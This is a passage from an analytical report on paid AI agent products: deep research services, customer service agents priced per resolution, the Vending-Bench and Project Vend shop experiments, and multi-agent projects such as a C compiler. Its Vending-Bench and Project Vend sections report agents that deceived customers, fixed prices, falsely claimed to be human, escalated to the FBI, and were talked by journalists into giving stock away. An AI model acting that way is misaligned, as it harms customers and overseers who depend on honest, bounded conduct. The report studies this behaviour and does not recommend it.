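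## Deep research products: paid work from agents that stop and forget

Coding products provide little evidence about unattended work, because most turns are short and a programmer is usually nearby. The research reports that AI companies sell as "deep research" provide better evidence. The customer orders a report, does something else, and comes back to a finished document. The agent works for minutes rather than days and then stops. The service therefore tests whether customers will pay for autonomous work from an agent that carries little or nothing into its next job.

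### From question to report

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced an agent inside ChatGPT that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. In one of its examples, a researcher asked how a standard mathematical model predicts the way gas mixtures dissolve in glassy polymers, and where the model fails. OpenAI puts the time saved at four hours.

Before the research starts, ChatGPT may ask a clarifying question. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, a smaller model handles this step. It collects the user's goals and constraints, then rewrites the request as a longer, more exact prompt for the research model. In the current product, described in OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can also edit a proposed research plan and interrupt the run to change its focus or sources.

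The research follows the same loop as the README job, with web pages in place of files. In the polymer example, the agent searched for the topic and opened a freely available journal article. Two equations in the article seemed to be images, and the agent considered looking for an older paper that contained them. One search briefly led it to superconducting cables. After several more searches, it had the equations and a list of the model's weaknesses, so it chose its citations, outlined the sections and wrote the report. OpenAI had trained the agent with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, which taught it to plan, backtrack and change direction when a page was useless.

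The run then ends, and the report stays in the chat. Deleting the chat deletes the report. The agent can read from connected services such as Google Drive but can't change anything in them.

### Four versions and their limits

At launch, OpenAI said a report would take 5 to 30 minutes, and its developer guide still says tens of minutes. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, sets a maximum of 60 minutes and says most reports should finish within 20. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* promises answers in minutes, although Reed's *Claude's Research Feature Can Now Spend 45 Minutes Looking for Answers* gives 45 minutes as the maximum. According to a guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, the search company Perplexity's agent takes 5 to 15 minutes to read 50 to 100 or more sources and write about 3,000 words.

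| Product | Running time | Price | Limit on use | Link to earlier reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | 5–30 minutes at launch | Included in plans from $20 to $500 a month | Varies by plan | Report stays in its chat |
| Gemini Deep Research | Usually under 20 minutes, at most 60 (developer version) | Included in the Gemini app; developers pay about $1–7 a report | Computing allowance, refreshed every five hours up to a weekly cap | Developers can attach a stored run to a new request |
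| Claude Research | Up to 45 minutes | Paid plans only, from $20 a month | Same allowance as ordinary chat | Can search connected email and documents |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 5–15 minutes | $20 or $200 a month, with some free use | About 20 a month on the $20 plan in March 2026 | User keeps an editable file |

The ChatGPT prices come from OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Perplexity's limit is the least certain entry because its source, AI Price Tracker, also lists three reports a day on the free plan, which would give free users far more reports than people who pay $20.

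Limits on deep research have changed often. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed 25 reports a month on its $20 plan and 250 on its $200 plan. Google once offered five reports a month to people without a plan and up to 120 a day to its top subscribers, before switching in May 2026 to allowances based on computing use. Allowances can run out quickly. In *Claude.AI Pro Plan quotas too small for deep research* (2026), a subscriber complains of reaching the usage limit within minutes of requesting research on a merger of two American energy companies. The subscriber had chosen the Sonnet model because an earlier run on Opus had used up the whole allowance.

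Google's developer version stores the record of each finished run for one day on the free tier and 55 days on the paid tier, according to a reply in the forum thread *Deep Research Agent API Questions for Rate Limits and Costs*. To ask a follow-up, a developer sends the old run's identifier with the new question, and the model receives the old record. Without the identifier, the next request starts without any record of the earlier run. Continuity therefore depends on Google's storage and the developer's decision to use it, much as Codex's continuity depends on its harness resending the history.

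### Anthropic's lead agent and its helpers

Even a single report may be the work of several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that reads the question, decides on an approach and writes its plan to a memory file. It saves the plan because the system cuts off any history beyond the lead's 200,000-token context window. The lead then creates helpers, usually three to five at once, and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and limits on what to cover.

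Each helper gets only part of the job. It searches in its own context window, returns only its findings, and then stops. The lead combines the findings and decides whether to send out more helpers. When the lead has enough, a separate citation agent goes through the report and matches claims to sources.

Anthropic tested this arrangement on its own set of research questions, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Sonnet 4 as the helpers. The team of agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched them one at a time and failed.

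That result is weaker evidence for dividing the work than it seems, because the team also used far more computing. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's use. Anthropic also analysed scores on BrowseComp, which tests whether browsing agents can find hard-to-locate information. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95 percent. Much of the 90.2 percent could therefore come from using more tokens, and a fair test would give the lone agent the same token budget. It would have trouble using that budget, though, because its context window would fill up long before the helpers' combined windows did.

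Anthropic says, in a passage Willison quotes, that running helpers in parallel and letting each one use several tools at once also cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. Willison had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until he read Anthropic's post.

In early versions, lead agents created 50 helpers for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with too many updates. Human testers also noticed that the agents preferred websites written to rank well in search engines over academic papers. Better instructions helped with these problems. A harder problem is that agents pass findings to one another as summaries, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs. Research tolerates this better than most work because agents can look into separate questions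 independently, such as who sits on each company's board. Anthropic thought in 2025 that most coding had fewer tasks than research that agents could do in parallel.

### Test scores

OpenAI's launch scores are nearly two years old, so they aren't a good guide to how today's products perform. They still show how research quality depends on the length and number of runs.

GAIA is a public benchmark of practical questions at three levels of difficulty. Most of the questions require browsing and other tools. One question is which compound was studied in the one paper from a 2012 conference that never mentions plasmons. To answer it, the agent has to find the proceedings, rule out the other papers and read the one that remains. OpenAI found that answers to the benchmark had leaked online and blocked several websites to keep the test fair.

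| GAIA score, February 2025 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best system | 67.9% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 63.6% |
| Deep research, one run | 74.3% | 69.1% | 47.6% | 67.4% |
| Deep research, consensus of 64 runs | 78.7% | 73.2% | 58.0% | 72.6% |

In the last row, OpenAI ran the agent 64 times on each question and took the most common answer. The runs did not need to share information. On the hardest questions, voting added more than ten points, about twice the new agent's gain over the previous best system. The improvement from voting came from repetition rather than from a longer-lived agent, though 64 runs are expensive and voting works only when answers are short enough to compare.

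OpenAI also highlighted deep research's score of 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. OpenAI's earlier o1 model had scored 9.1 percent. Deep research could browse and run Python code, so its higher score could reflect better reasoning, better access to information, or both.

OpenAI also tested the agent on research tasks set by experts. The pass rate rose with the number of tool calls allowed, so a tight limit on a run would lower quality somewhat. A task's estimated economic value was a better guide to success than the time it would take a person. OpenAI concludes that different things are difficult for models and for people, which is another reason to be wary of a cap defined in human hours.

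More recent claims come from companies promoting their own products. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announces a large improvement on standard benchmarks for Google's more thorough research agent. *What's New in Advanced Deep Research* (Camacho) says Perplexity's version matches or beats its competitors at fact-finding and professional due diligence.

### What a report is worth

Google estimates that a typical report takes about 80 searches, 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens, and costs a developer $1 to $3. Deep Research Max may use 160 searches and 900,000 input tokens, for $3 to $7. OpenAI's *o3-deep-research* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens, $2.50 per million for input the model has recently processed, and $40 per million output tokens. If 60 percent of the input were billed at the lower rate, Google's typical report would cost $0.38 for that input,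 $1.00 for the rest of the input and $2.40 for output, or about $3.80 before any search fees.

The labour it replaces costs much more. According to TelecomTalk, Sam Altman said at the launch that deep research could do tasks that would otherwise take hours or days and cost hundreds of dollars. The polymer question fits that description, since four hours of a specialist's time at an assumed $60 an hour would cost $240.

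That is a best case, because OpenAI picked the example and someone still has to check the report. At launch, OpenAI warned that the agent sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling rumours from authoritative sources, and often failed to convey uncertainty. If only half of the reports are usable and each takes an hour to check, the average saving is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 hour, or $60, which is still many times the price of the report.

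AI companies collect very little of that gain. A ChatGPT subscriber who used the full April 2025 allowance paid 80 cents a report on either plan ($20 for 25 or $200 for 250), even if the whole fee is counted toward deep research. The fee also covers image generation, coding and ordinary chat, so deep research has no separate revenue figure. It may be worth more to these companies as a reason to subscribe than as a separate product.

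At $3 a report, earning $1 billion a year would require about 333 million reports, or 6.4 million a week. Fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users could reach that volume by ordering one report a week each, which is easy to imagine. But $1 billion is only about 2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

Deep research therefore shows that valuable autonomous work doesn't always need persistence, but it doesn't refute the weaker and commercially more important claim that very large revenue requires it. These prices could even support that claim. Four companies sell much the same report, and a customer loses nothing by switching between them because none of the agents has information about the customer that the others lack. An agent that had spent a year learning how an investment firm works would be harder to replace, so its owner might be able to charge more. Cheap reports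 from agents with no memory can't show whether customers would pay more for such an agent.

### One goal for twenty minutes

The agent stops and forgets between reports, but during a run it pursues a single goal through dozens of searches and changes its approach when it learns something new. It meets the basic conditions of AE-1, the agency indicator, more clearly than the README agent because OpenAI trained it for this kind of goal pursuit. AE-1 sets no minimum duration, so stopping after 20 minutes doesn't disqualify the agent. Anthropic's team of agents is a less unified candidate, but its lead agent keeps track of the whole question from start to finish.

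### Monitoring, follow-up and the products that blur the line

An analyst who follows a company wants to know what changed this week without having to explain again which rumours turned out to be false. Some of this demand can be met without a persistent agent. Haas and Tadepalli suggest using Deep Research Max for a nightly job that has due diligence reports ready for a team of analysts by morning. A new agent could write each report, with the previous night's attached as a file. Google is also working with the financial data companies FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook so that shared customers can search their databases. For these customers, much of the value comes from the data, which is available every night even if the agent doesn't remember it.

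Files can replace memory only for what someone writes down. An analyst might reject a source in conversation without recording the decision, and the next run would cite it again. ChatGPT's Pro plans include a memory feature alongside deep research, so subscribers may already have the persistence that a single run lacks.

Perplexity has gone further with Computer, an agent it calls an "independent digital worker" and includes in its $200 Max plan. Ordinary searches have no extra charge, but Computer uses credits, of which Max subscribers get 10,000 a month. According to Perplexity's *What is Computer*, a task pauses if the credits run out and resumes when the user has more. A task could therefore run for 20 minutes on Monday and finish on Thursday. A cap on running time would have to specify whether the days in between count.

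Like Anthropic's token billing, Perplexity's credits let it charge heavy users more than a flat fee. According to Sacra's *Perplexity sells compute not seats*, the company first tightened the limits on its $20 plan to move heavy users to Max, then added credits on top. Android Authority's *Perplexity Pro users claim usage limits have been drastically cut* (2026) reports that subscribers complained of reaching their weekly limits much sooner than before. Perplexity evidently expects to earn more from an agent that carries out whole workflows than from one that writes reports. But credits, like tokens, don't show whether a customer bought one long job or many short ones.

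### Ten minutes, one hour, one day

A one-day or even one-hour cap on running time would not affect the deep research products described here. Google already stops its agent at 60 minutes, and the others give shorter times. OpenAI lets developers limit the number of tool calls in a run and recommends this as the main way to control cost and delay. This limit is similar to Osogami's autonomy limit, except that customers choose it to save money.

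If running times were spread evenly across the published ranges, a ten-minute cap would interrupt 80 percent of ChatGPT's runs and half of Perplexity's. Companies could avoid much of the disruption by dividing the work among several agents. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90 percent on some complex questions this way, which would reduce an hour's research to six minutes. If the extra agents raised the cost as much as they did in Anthropic's data, a $1 to $3 report would cost about $4 to $11, still far less than an hour of an analyst's time. The increase would affect subscribers more than developers, because each report would use more of their allowance. The cap would most affect questions in which each finding determines the next search, because extra agents can't start until they know what to look for.

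A ban on persistence would stop Google's developers from attaching a stored run to a new request, and might make Perplexity cancel paused tasks instead of resuming them. It would have little effect on the basic product. A customer could still download a report and attach it to a later question, unless the rule also prohibited agents from reading documents written by earlier agents.

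## Operations agents: customer service and running a business

Operations work is the routine running of a company, such as answering customers, paying invoices and ordering stock. Most operations agents handle a single case, such as a support ticket or an insurance claim, and stop when it closes. A few experimental agents instead pursue an open-ended goal, usually profit, for weeks or for a simulated year. Limiting how long an agent can run to an hour or a day would hardly affect those that handle single cases, but it would rule out an agent that runs a shop as one continuous job. Almost all public revenue figures are for agents that handle single cases.

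### The price of a resolved ticket

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a parcel hasn't arrived. A service agent looks up the order, checks the courier's tracking page and either sends a replacement or passes the case to a person. Under outcome-based pricing, the shop pays for the result, however long the agent took.

Intercom, a customer service software company that has since renamed itself Fin after its agent, charges $0.99 for each resolution. It charges at most once per conversation, even if the agent takes several actions. The company also charges $0.99 when the agent completes a set procedure that ends with a person taking over, and $9.99 when it identifies a promising sales lead.

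A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or asks for no more help, even if the problem remains unsolved. Abbas (2026), in *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?*, says that 24 hours of silence is enough, though he works for a competitor, Macha. Intercom says that a phone call also counts if the caller gets one answer and then hangs up. The shop can therefore pay as much for a customer who gave up in frustration as for one who got a new parcel.

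Stripe, which supplies Fin's billing system, explains the reasoning behind this model. A company with 1,000 customer service employees might eventually need only 200, so a fee per employee would bring in less as the agent got better. With a fee per conversation, customers would pay for failures as well as successes.

Sierra, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, also charges for outcomes. Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* puts Sierra's price at about $1.50 per resolution, which is only a rough guide because the company doesn't publish a price list. Decagon, a rival, charges nothing if a person has to take over.

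Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, launched its agent platform, Agentforce, in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whatever the result. In 2025 it added prepaid Flex Credits, which worked out at 10 cents per action, such as looking up an order. Futurum Group's *Salesforce Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers have been buying more credits, a sign that they are using the agents they paid for.

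The table compares these terms for a hypothetical shop whose agent handles 1,500 conversations in a month and resolves 1,000 of them. Each conversation takes four actions, and the other 500 customers ask for a person, which Fin and Sierra don't charge for. Fin's terms are for a business that keeps another company's help desk software.

| Terms | Calculation | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $49 for the first 50 resolutions, then 950 × $0.99 | $989.50 |
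| Sierra, approximate price | 1,000 × $1.50 | $1,500 |
| Salesforce, per conversation (2024 price) | 1,500 × $2 | $3,000 |
| Salesforce, per action (2025 price) | 1,500 × 4 × $0.10 | $600 |

Fin earns about $1,000 for every thousand tickets it resolves, however long each one takes. Of these four arrangements, only the price per action brings in more from a longer case, and only if the case takes more steps.

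A seller can even lose money on long cases. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier for coding agents, a run of ten actions costs about $0.29 in tokens and a run of 100 costs about $5. A seller paying those prices and charging $0.99 per case would keep about 70 cents on the short case and lose about $4 on the long one. Fin uses its own model, Apex, which is probably cheaper to run, but Fin still has a reason to close each case quickly.

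Some cases stay open for days, for instance while a courier searches for a parcel. The agent doesn't need to run during the wait, because the ticket stores the earlier messages and a new run can read them when the customer or courier replies.

### What the sellers earn

Salesforce has published more figures than its rivals. CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings* reports that Agentforce's annualized revenue passed $500 million in late 2025. By then, Salesforce had closed more than 18,500 Agentforce deals, about 9,500 of them paid, so the average paid deal was worth roughly $53,000 a year. The later figures come from Salesforce (2026) and Faisal's (2026) *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*.

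| Quarter ended | Agentforce annualized revenue | Agent tasks in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over $500 million | No figure |
| April 2026 | About $1.2 billion | About 1.6 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $1.5 billion | 3.2 billion, later restated as 4 billion |
| October 2026 | No figure | 7.2 billion |

The July revenue figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier ones. That quarter, Salesforce widened the definition of Agentforce revenue to include Slackbot, an assistant inside its Slack messaging service, and Headless 360, which opens Salesforce's data and functions to outside agents. Some of the $300 million increase since April may therefore come from the new definition. Even with these additions, Agentforce supplied only about 3 percent of the company's $11.3 billion in revenue for the quarter.

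An annualized $1.5 billion is about $375 million a quarter. Spread over 3.2 billion tasks, that is about 12 cents each, or 9 cents on the restated count. A "task" in Salesforce's statistics must be much smaller than a resolved ticket, and is probably closer to a single action. This is a rough estimate because the task count also includes work in Slack that some customers may get with a licence.

In December 2026 Salesforce stopped publishing Agentforce revenue and reported only the number of tasks. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) confirms that number as 7.2 billion, 80 percent above the restated 4 billion. Faisal cites the news site Semafor's observation that companies usually drop a figure when it no longer makes them look good, but the omission doesn't mean revenue fell.

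Another, more ordinary explanation is that Salesforce increasingly includes agents in the software licences customers already buy, which makes revenue from agents hard to separate. Salesforce had already reorganised its accounts into two broad categories because, it said, Agentforce was now part of every application. In September it removed the Agentforce name from some of its main products (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*). OpenAI's agent forecasts similarly became harder to interpret when the company built agents into ChatGPT.

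Salesforce has been buying companies that sell customer service agents. It agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the purchase has closed and that Salesforce has also agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service. The two prices total about four times Agentforce's annualized revenue in July, though Fin's price also covers its help desk software.

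Sierra said that its annualized revenue passed $100 million in November 2025. At $1.50 per resolution, that is about 67 million resolutions a year. Customer service agents are a real business, but still a small one compared with coding. Agentforce's $1.5 billion is about a tenth of the outside estimate for Claude Code in August. The companies that make general-purpose models receive only part of the revenue from customer service agents, and none of it when Fin uses Apex.

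### Running a vending machine for a year

The leading test of whether an agent can pursue one business goal for a long time is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

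These jobs are not difficult individually, but doing them consistently over a run of more than 20 million tokens is hard. The model's context holds only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so the model also has a notepad and searchable storage for anything it will need later.

In five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the simulation once. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one run, the agent wrongly assumed an order had arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Other models forgot orders or spent the rest of a run on legal threats against a supplier.

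Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when a run went wrong and when its context window filled up, so the evidence doesn't support the explanation that the agents ran out of memory. Usually, an agent made a small mistake about a delivery, then tried to explain the consequences in increasingly strange ways. Long runs made the failures worse because each new message built on the last. A fresh run that began by checking the stock and the bank balance might have recovered.

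Newer models stay on task for much longer. Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2* in November 2025. It simulates a full year, with less honest suppliers and customers who ask for refunds. Models again start with $500 and are scored on their bank balance at the end of the year.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $574 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1,473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 |
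| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $8,018 |

Opus 4.6 is now ten months old, and later models may well earn more. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Opus 4.6's higher profits came with bad behaviour. It promised a refund that it never paid and, in a version with competing machines, organised price-fixing. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, so this isn't good evidence of how it would behave with ordinary instructions, but a shop owner would still want to check for such behaviour.

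### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods. In *Project Vend* (2025), a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes because employees asked for them as a joke, then sold them at a loss. It also gave discounts to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. For about a day, it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

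*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a better-run shop, with branches in New York and London. Claudius ran on Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and it now had proper records of customers, stock and costs. Loss-making weeks mostly stopped. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. For example, Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting for an order, which made its quotes higher but more realistic.

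Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and keep Claudius to its targets. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Seymour approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. A third agent, which designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a clear job of its own.

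The shop was still easy to manipulate. When *The Wall Street Journal* installed a version of Claudius in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away nearly all of its stock and order a PlayStation 5, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

The improved shop may not be a better example of unified agency than the first one. It pursued one goal for months, but three agents divided the work, and the gains came largely from records and rules outside the model. Better models arrived at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their contribution from that of the procedures.

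### Who would pay for an agent that runs a business?

Vending-Bench gives a rough idea of what an AI company could earn from such an agent at today's prices. A run of the second version produces 60 million to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $1,200 to $2,000 at the Opus 5.5 price of $20 per million. With input charges added, the company would earn a few thousand dollars from an agent that manages a small shop for a year. The output tokens alone would cost about as much as having Fin resolve 1,200 to 2,000 tickets, which a medium-sized retailer could get through in a month.

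At $5,000 a year each, 200,000 such agents would earn $1 billion a year. No seller reports anything close to that from agents that manage a whole business. This lack of revenue is weak evidence about future demand, because these agents only recently became able to make a steady profit even in a simulation. An agent that could manage a warehouse or a chain of shops would be worth far more than one that sells crisps.

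Companies buy agents for continuous work such as monitoring computer systems, following up with suppliers and processing invoices. Vendors often describe these agents as "always on", usually meaning the service rather than a single run. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, lets a business start an agent when a new email arrives or a file appears in a folder. Ordinary software checks for these events all year, while each run of the agent may last a minute.

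Buying parts for a factory could work the same way. When stock falls below 500 units, the inventory system starts an agent, which compares suppliers, places an order and stops. Two days later, a supplier's email about a delay starts the agent again, and it reads the order and decides whether to buy elsewhere.

This design can miss small, recurring problems. A supplier that is always a day late may never trigger an alert, and each run will treat the latest delay as the first unless it checks the delivery history. An agent with lasting memory might notice the pattern without anyone telling it to look. A weekly run that only reads the records might also notice it, but someone would have to think of setting that up in advance.

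A cap on running time would have little effect on agents that start in response to events. A rule that counted all the runs in a process as one agent, because they share a goal and records, could stop nearly all of this work. Osogami's approach, which counts connected actions together, is close to such a rule.

### What buyers expect

In June 2025 the research company Gartner made the best-known forecast about agent projects, predicting that businesses would cancel more than 40 percent of them by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually sold them, and that the rest had renamed chatbots and older automation software.

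Gartner's prediction is a judgement rather than a survey result. The same announcement includes a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025, in which 19 percent said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42 percent said it had invested cautiously. People who attend a webinar are probably more interested in its subject than most managers are. Gartner also sells advice to businesses that buy technology, so it benefits if they think the choice is difficult. Cancelled projects don't necessarily reduce revenue, since a company might abandon ten small trials and spend more on the one that worked.

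More recent reports suggest that buyers are still uncertain. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*, from August 2026, describes customers who doubt their data and organisations are ready for agents. Chen (2026), in *Agentforce ARR Tops 200% as Salesforce Stock Falls 3%*, cites a February survey of 500 finance leaders by DoiT and Sapio Research, in which 79 percent said their company's AI costs had overrun in the past year. DoiT sells services that control cloud computing costs, so it benefits from a high figure. Futurum Group found in a September survey that 46.9 percent were over their AI budget. Both results can be right, because a company that overran once in the past year may now be within budget.

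Neither survey is specifically about long-running agents, but worries about cost affect which kind of agent a company will buy. A business that pays $0.99 per resolution knows the most a conversation can cost, and if the agent keeps working without making progress, the seller pays for the tokens. A buyer who pays by the token for an agent to run a shop for a year has no such protection. Sellers could protect the buyer by taking a share of the profit instead, but they would then need an agent that reliably makes a profit.

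## Long projects done by many short-lived agents

A compiler or a web browser can take a human team months to build, and later parts of the work depend on earlier choices. In the best-known recent examples, developers divided this work among many agents, in one case more than a million, even though it seems to need a single agent that runs for days. If files and tests can keep the agents' work consistent, a horizon cap might slow such a project without stopping it.

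### Passing work from one session to the next

When a long job fills the context window, the harness can compact the history, as Codex does, or start a new session with an empty history and a written handoff that explains what exists and what to do next. Anthropic says in an engineering post on harness design that it once preferred new sessions because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its context filled up, and compaction alone didn't fix this.

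A new session needs good files to continue a project. A talk published by the conference series AI Engineer describes one way to provide them. The first session turns a request, such as building a copy of Slack, into lasting files that include a list of features. Each later session reads the files, builds one feature and updates the record. Several sessions can work at once if a coordinator assigns each a part of the project, much as the lead agent does in Anthropic's research system.

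Between steps, automatic tests can reject work that breaks the program, and a second agent can review the work. When Anthropic asked a single Opus 4.5 agent for a tool for making video games, the characters in games made with it didn't respond to the player's commands. A team of three agents produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. One planned, one built, and one evaluated the work by clicking through the running program. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning because early versions found real faults but approved the work anyway.

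Newer models need less of this help. Anthropic dropped the fresh starts with Opus 4.5 and the feature-by-feature schedule with Opus 4.6, which then worked on a music production program for over two hours in one compacted session. If one continuous session becomes the easiest way to do a long job, a cap that forces developers back to fresh starts will make long jobs harder, even where the old techniques still work.

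### Four projects

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes an especially clear case of long work by short sessions. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a program that translates C code into processor instructions. He ran 16 copies of a simple loop, each of which started a session of Opus 4.6, waited for it to finish and started another. No agent coordinated the rest. Each session claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with everyone else's and deleted the file.

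Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. Even if all 16 loops ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours (16 × 336 hours ÷ 2,000 is about 2.7), so a one-day cap on each session's running time would probably have made little difference.

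Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Compiling the Linux kernel caused the most trouble because it is one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's. A failure then pointed to those files, and each agent could work on a different selection. The finished compiler still produces slow code, and toward the end of the project new features often broke old ones. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) relays a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed but thought design matters more once AI automates the implementation.

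Cursor ran a larger experiment, which Fortune (2026) covered in January. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Planners created tasks, and workers completed them without considering the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor never intended the browser for outside use, so the line count is better evidence of the agents' endurance than of the code's quality.

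Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later design in which a root planner is responsible for the whole project. The planner writes no code, receives a report whenever one of its workers finishes, and summarises its own history when its context fills up. This design does depend on one long-lived agent, though other agents do most of the work.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme division of labour. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each agent chose a single move and saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Several agents voted on each move, and the system accepted an answer once it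 had three more votes than any other.

Suppose one agent is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. If the winning answer needs a lead of *v* votes, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)^(−s)

Without voting, an agent that gets one answer in a thousand wrong would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million steps. Requiring a lead of two votes at each step gives about a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The actual run, on the cheap model GPT-4.1 mini, made no mistakes. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, which is the hard part of most projects. Voting also fails if the agents tend to make the same mistake.

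The most valuable result came from OpenAI, whose *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. They had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The problem was one of six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million each. At the Opus 5.5 price of $20 per million, those tokens would cost $2.6 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

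OpenAI's staff also did some of the coordinating. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The project is good evidence that a long job can be divided among agents. It is weaker evidence that short-lived agents are enough, because OpenAI doesn't say how long each agent ran.

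### The arithmetic of splitting

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, provides a simple model of what splitting can save. The philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's data roughly fit an agent that has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. For a task of length *L* and a 50 percent horizon *h*, the chance of success is then

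2^(−L/h)

An agent with a ten-hour horizon that attempts a project that would take a person 40 hours succeeds 2⁻⁴ of the time, or about 6 percent. If it starts over after each failure, it needs 16 attempts on average, or 640 hours of work.

Now divide the project into *k* equal parts, with a perfect check after each part and a new attempt whenever one fails. Each part takes 2^(L/(kh)) attempts on average, so the expected work is

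k × (L/k) × 2^(L/(kh)) = L·2^(L/(kh))

When the project is split into eight parts, each part succeeds 71 percent of the time, and the whole project takes about 57 hours. The last column of the table adds an assumed hour of work for every check and handoff.

| Parts | Expected hours, free checks | Expected hours, one-hour checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 656 |
| 4 | 80 | 88 |
| 8 | 57 | 68 |
| 12 | 50 | 66 |
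| 40 | 43 | 86 |

Very small parts stop being worthwhile once checks use resources. But in this model, splitting has no benefit without checks, because the chance that eight unchecked parts all succeed is 0.71⁸, the same 6 percent as before.

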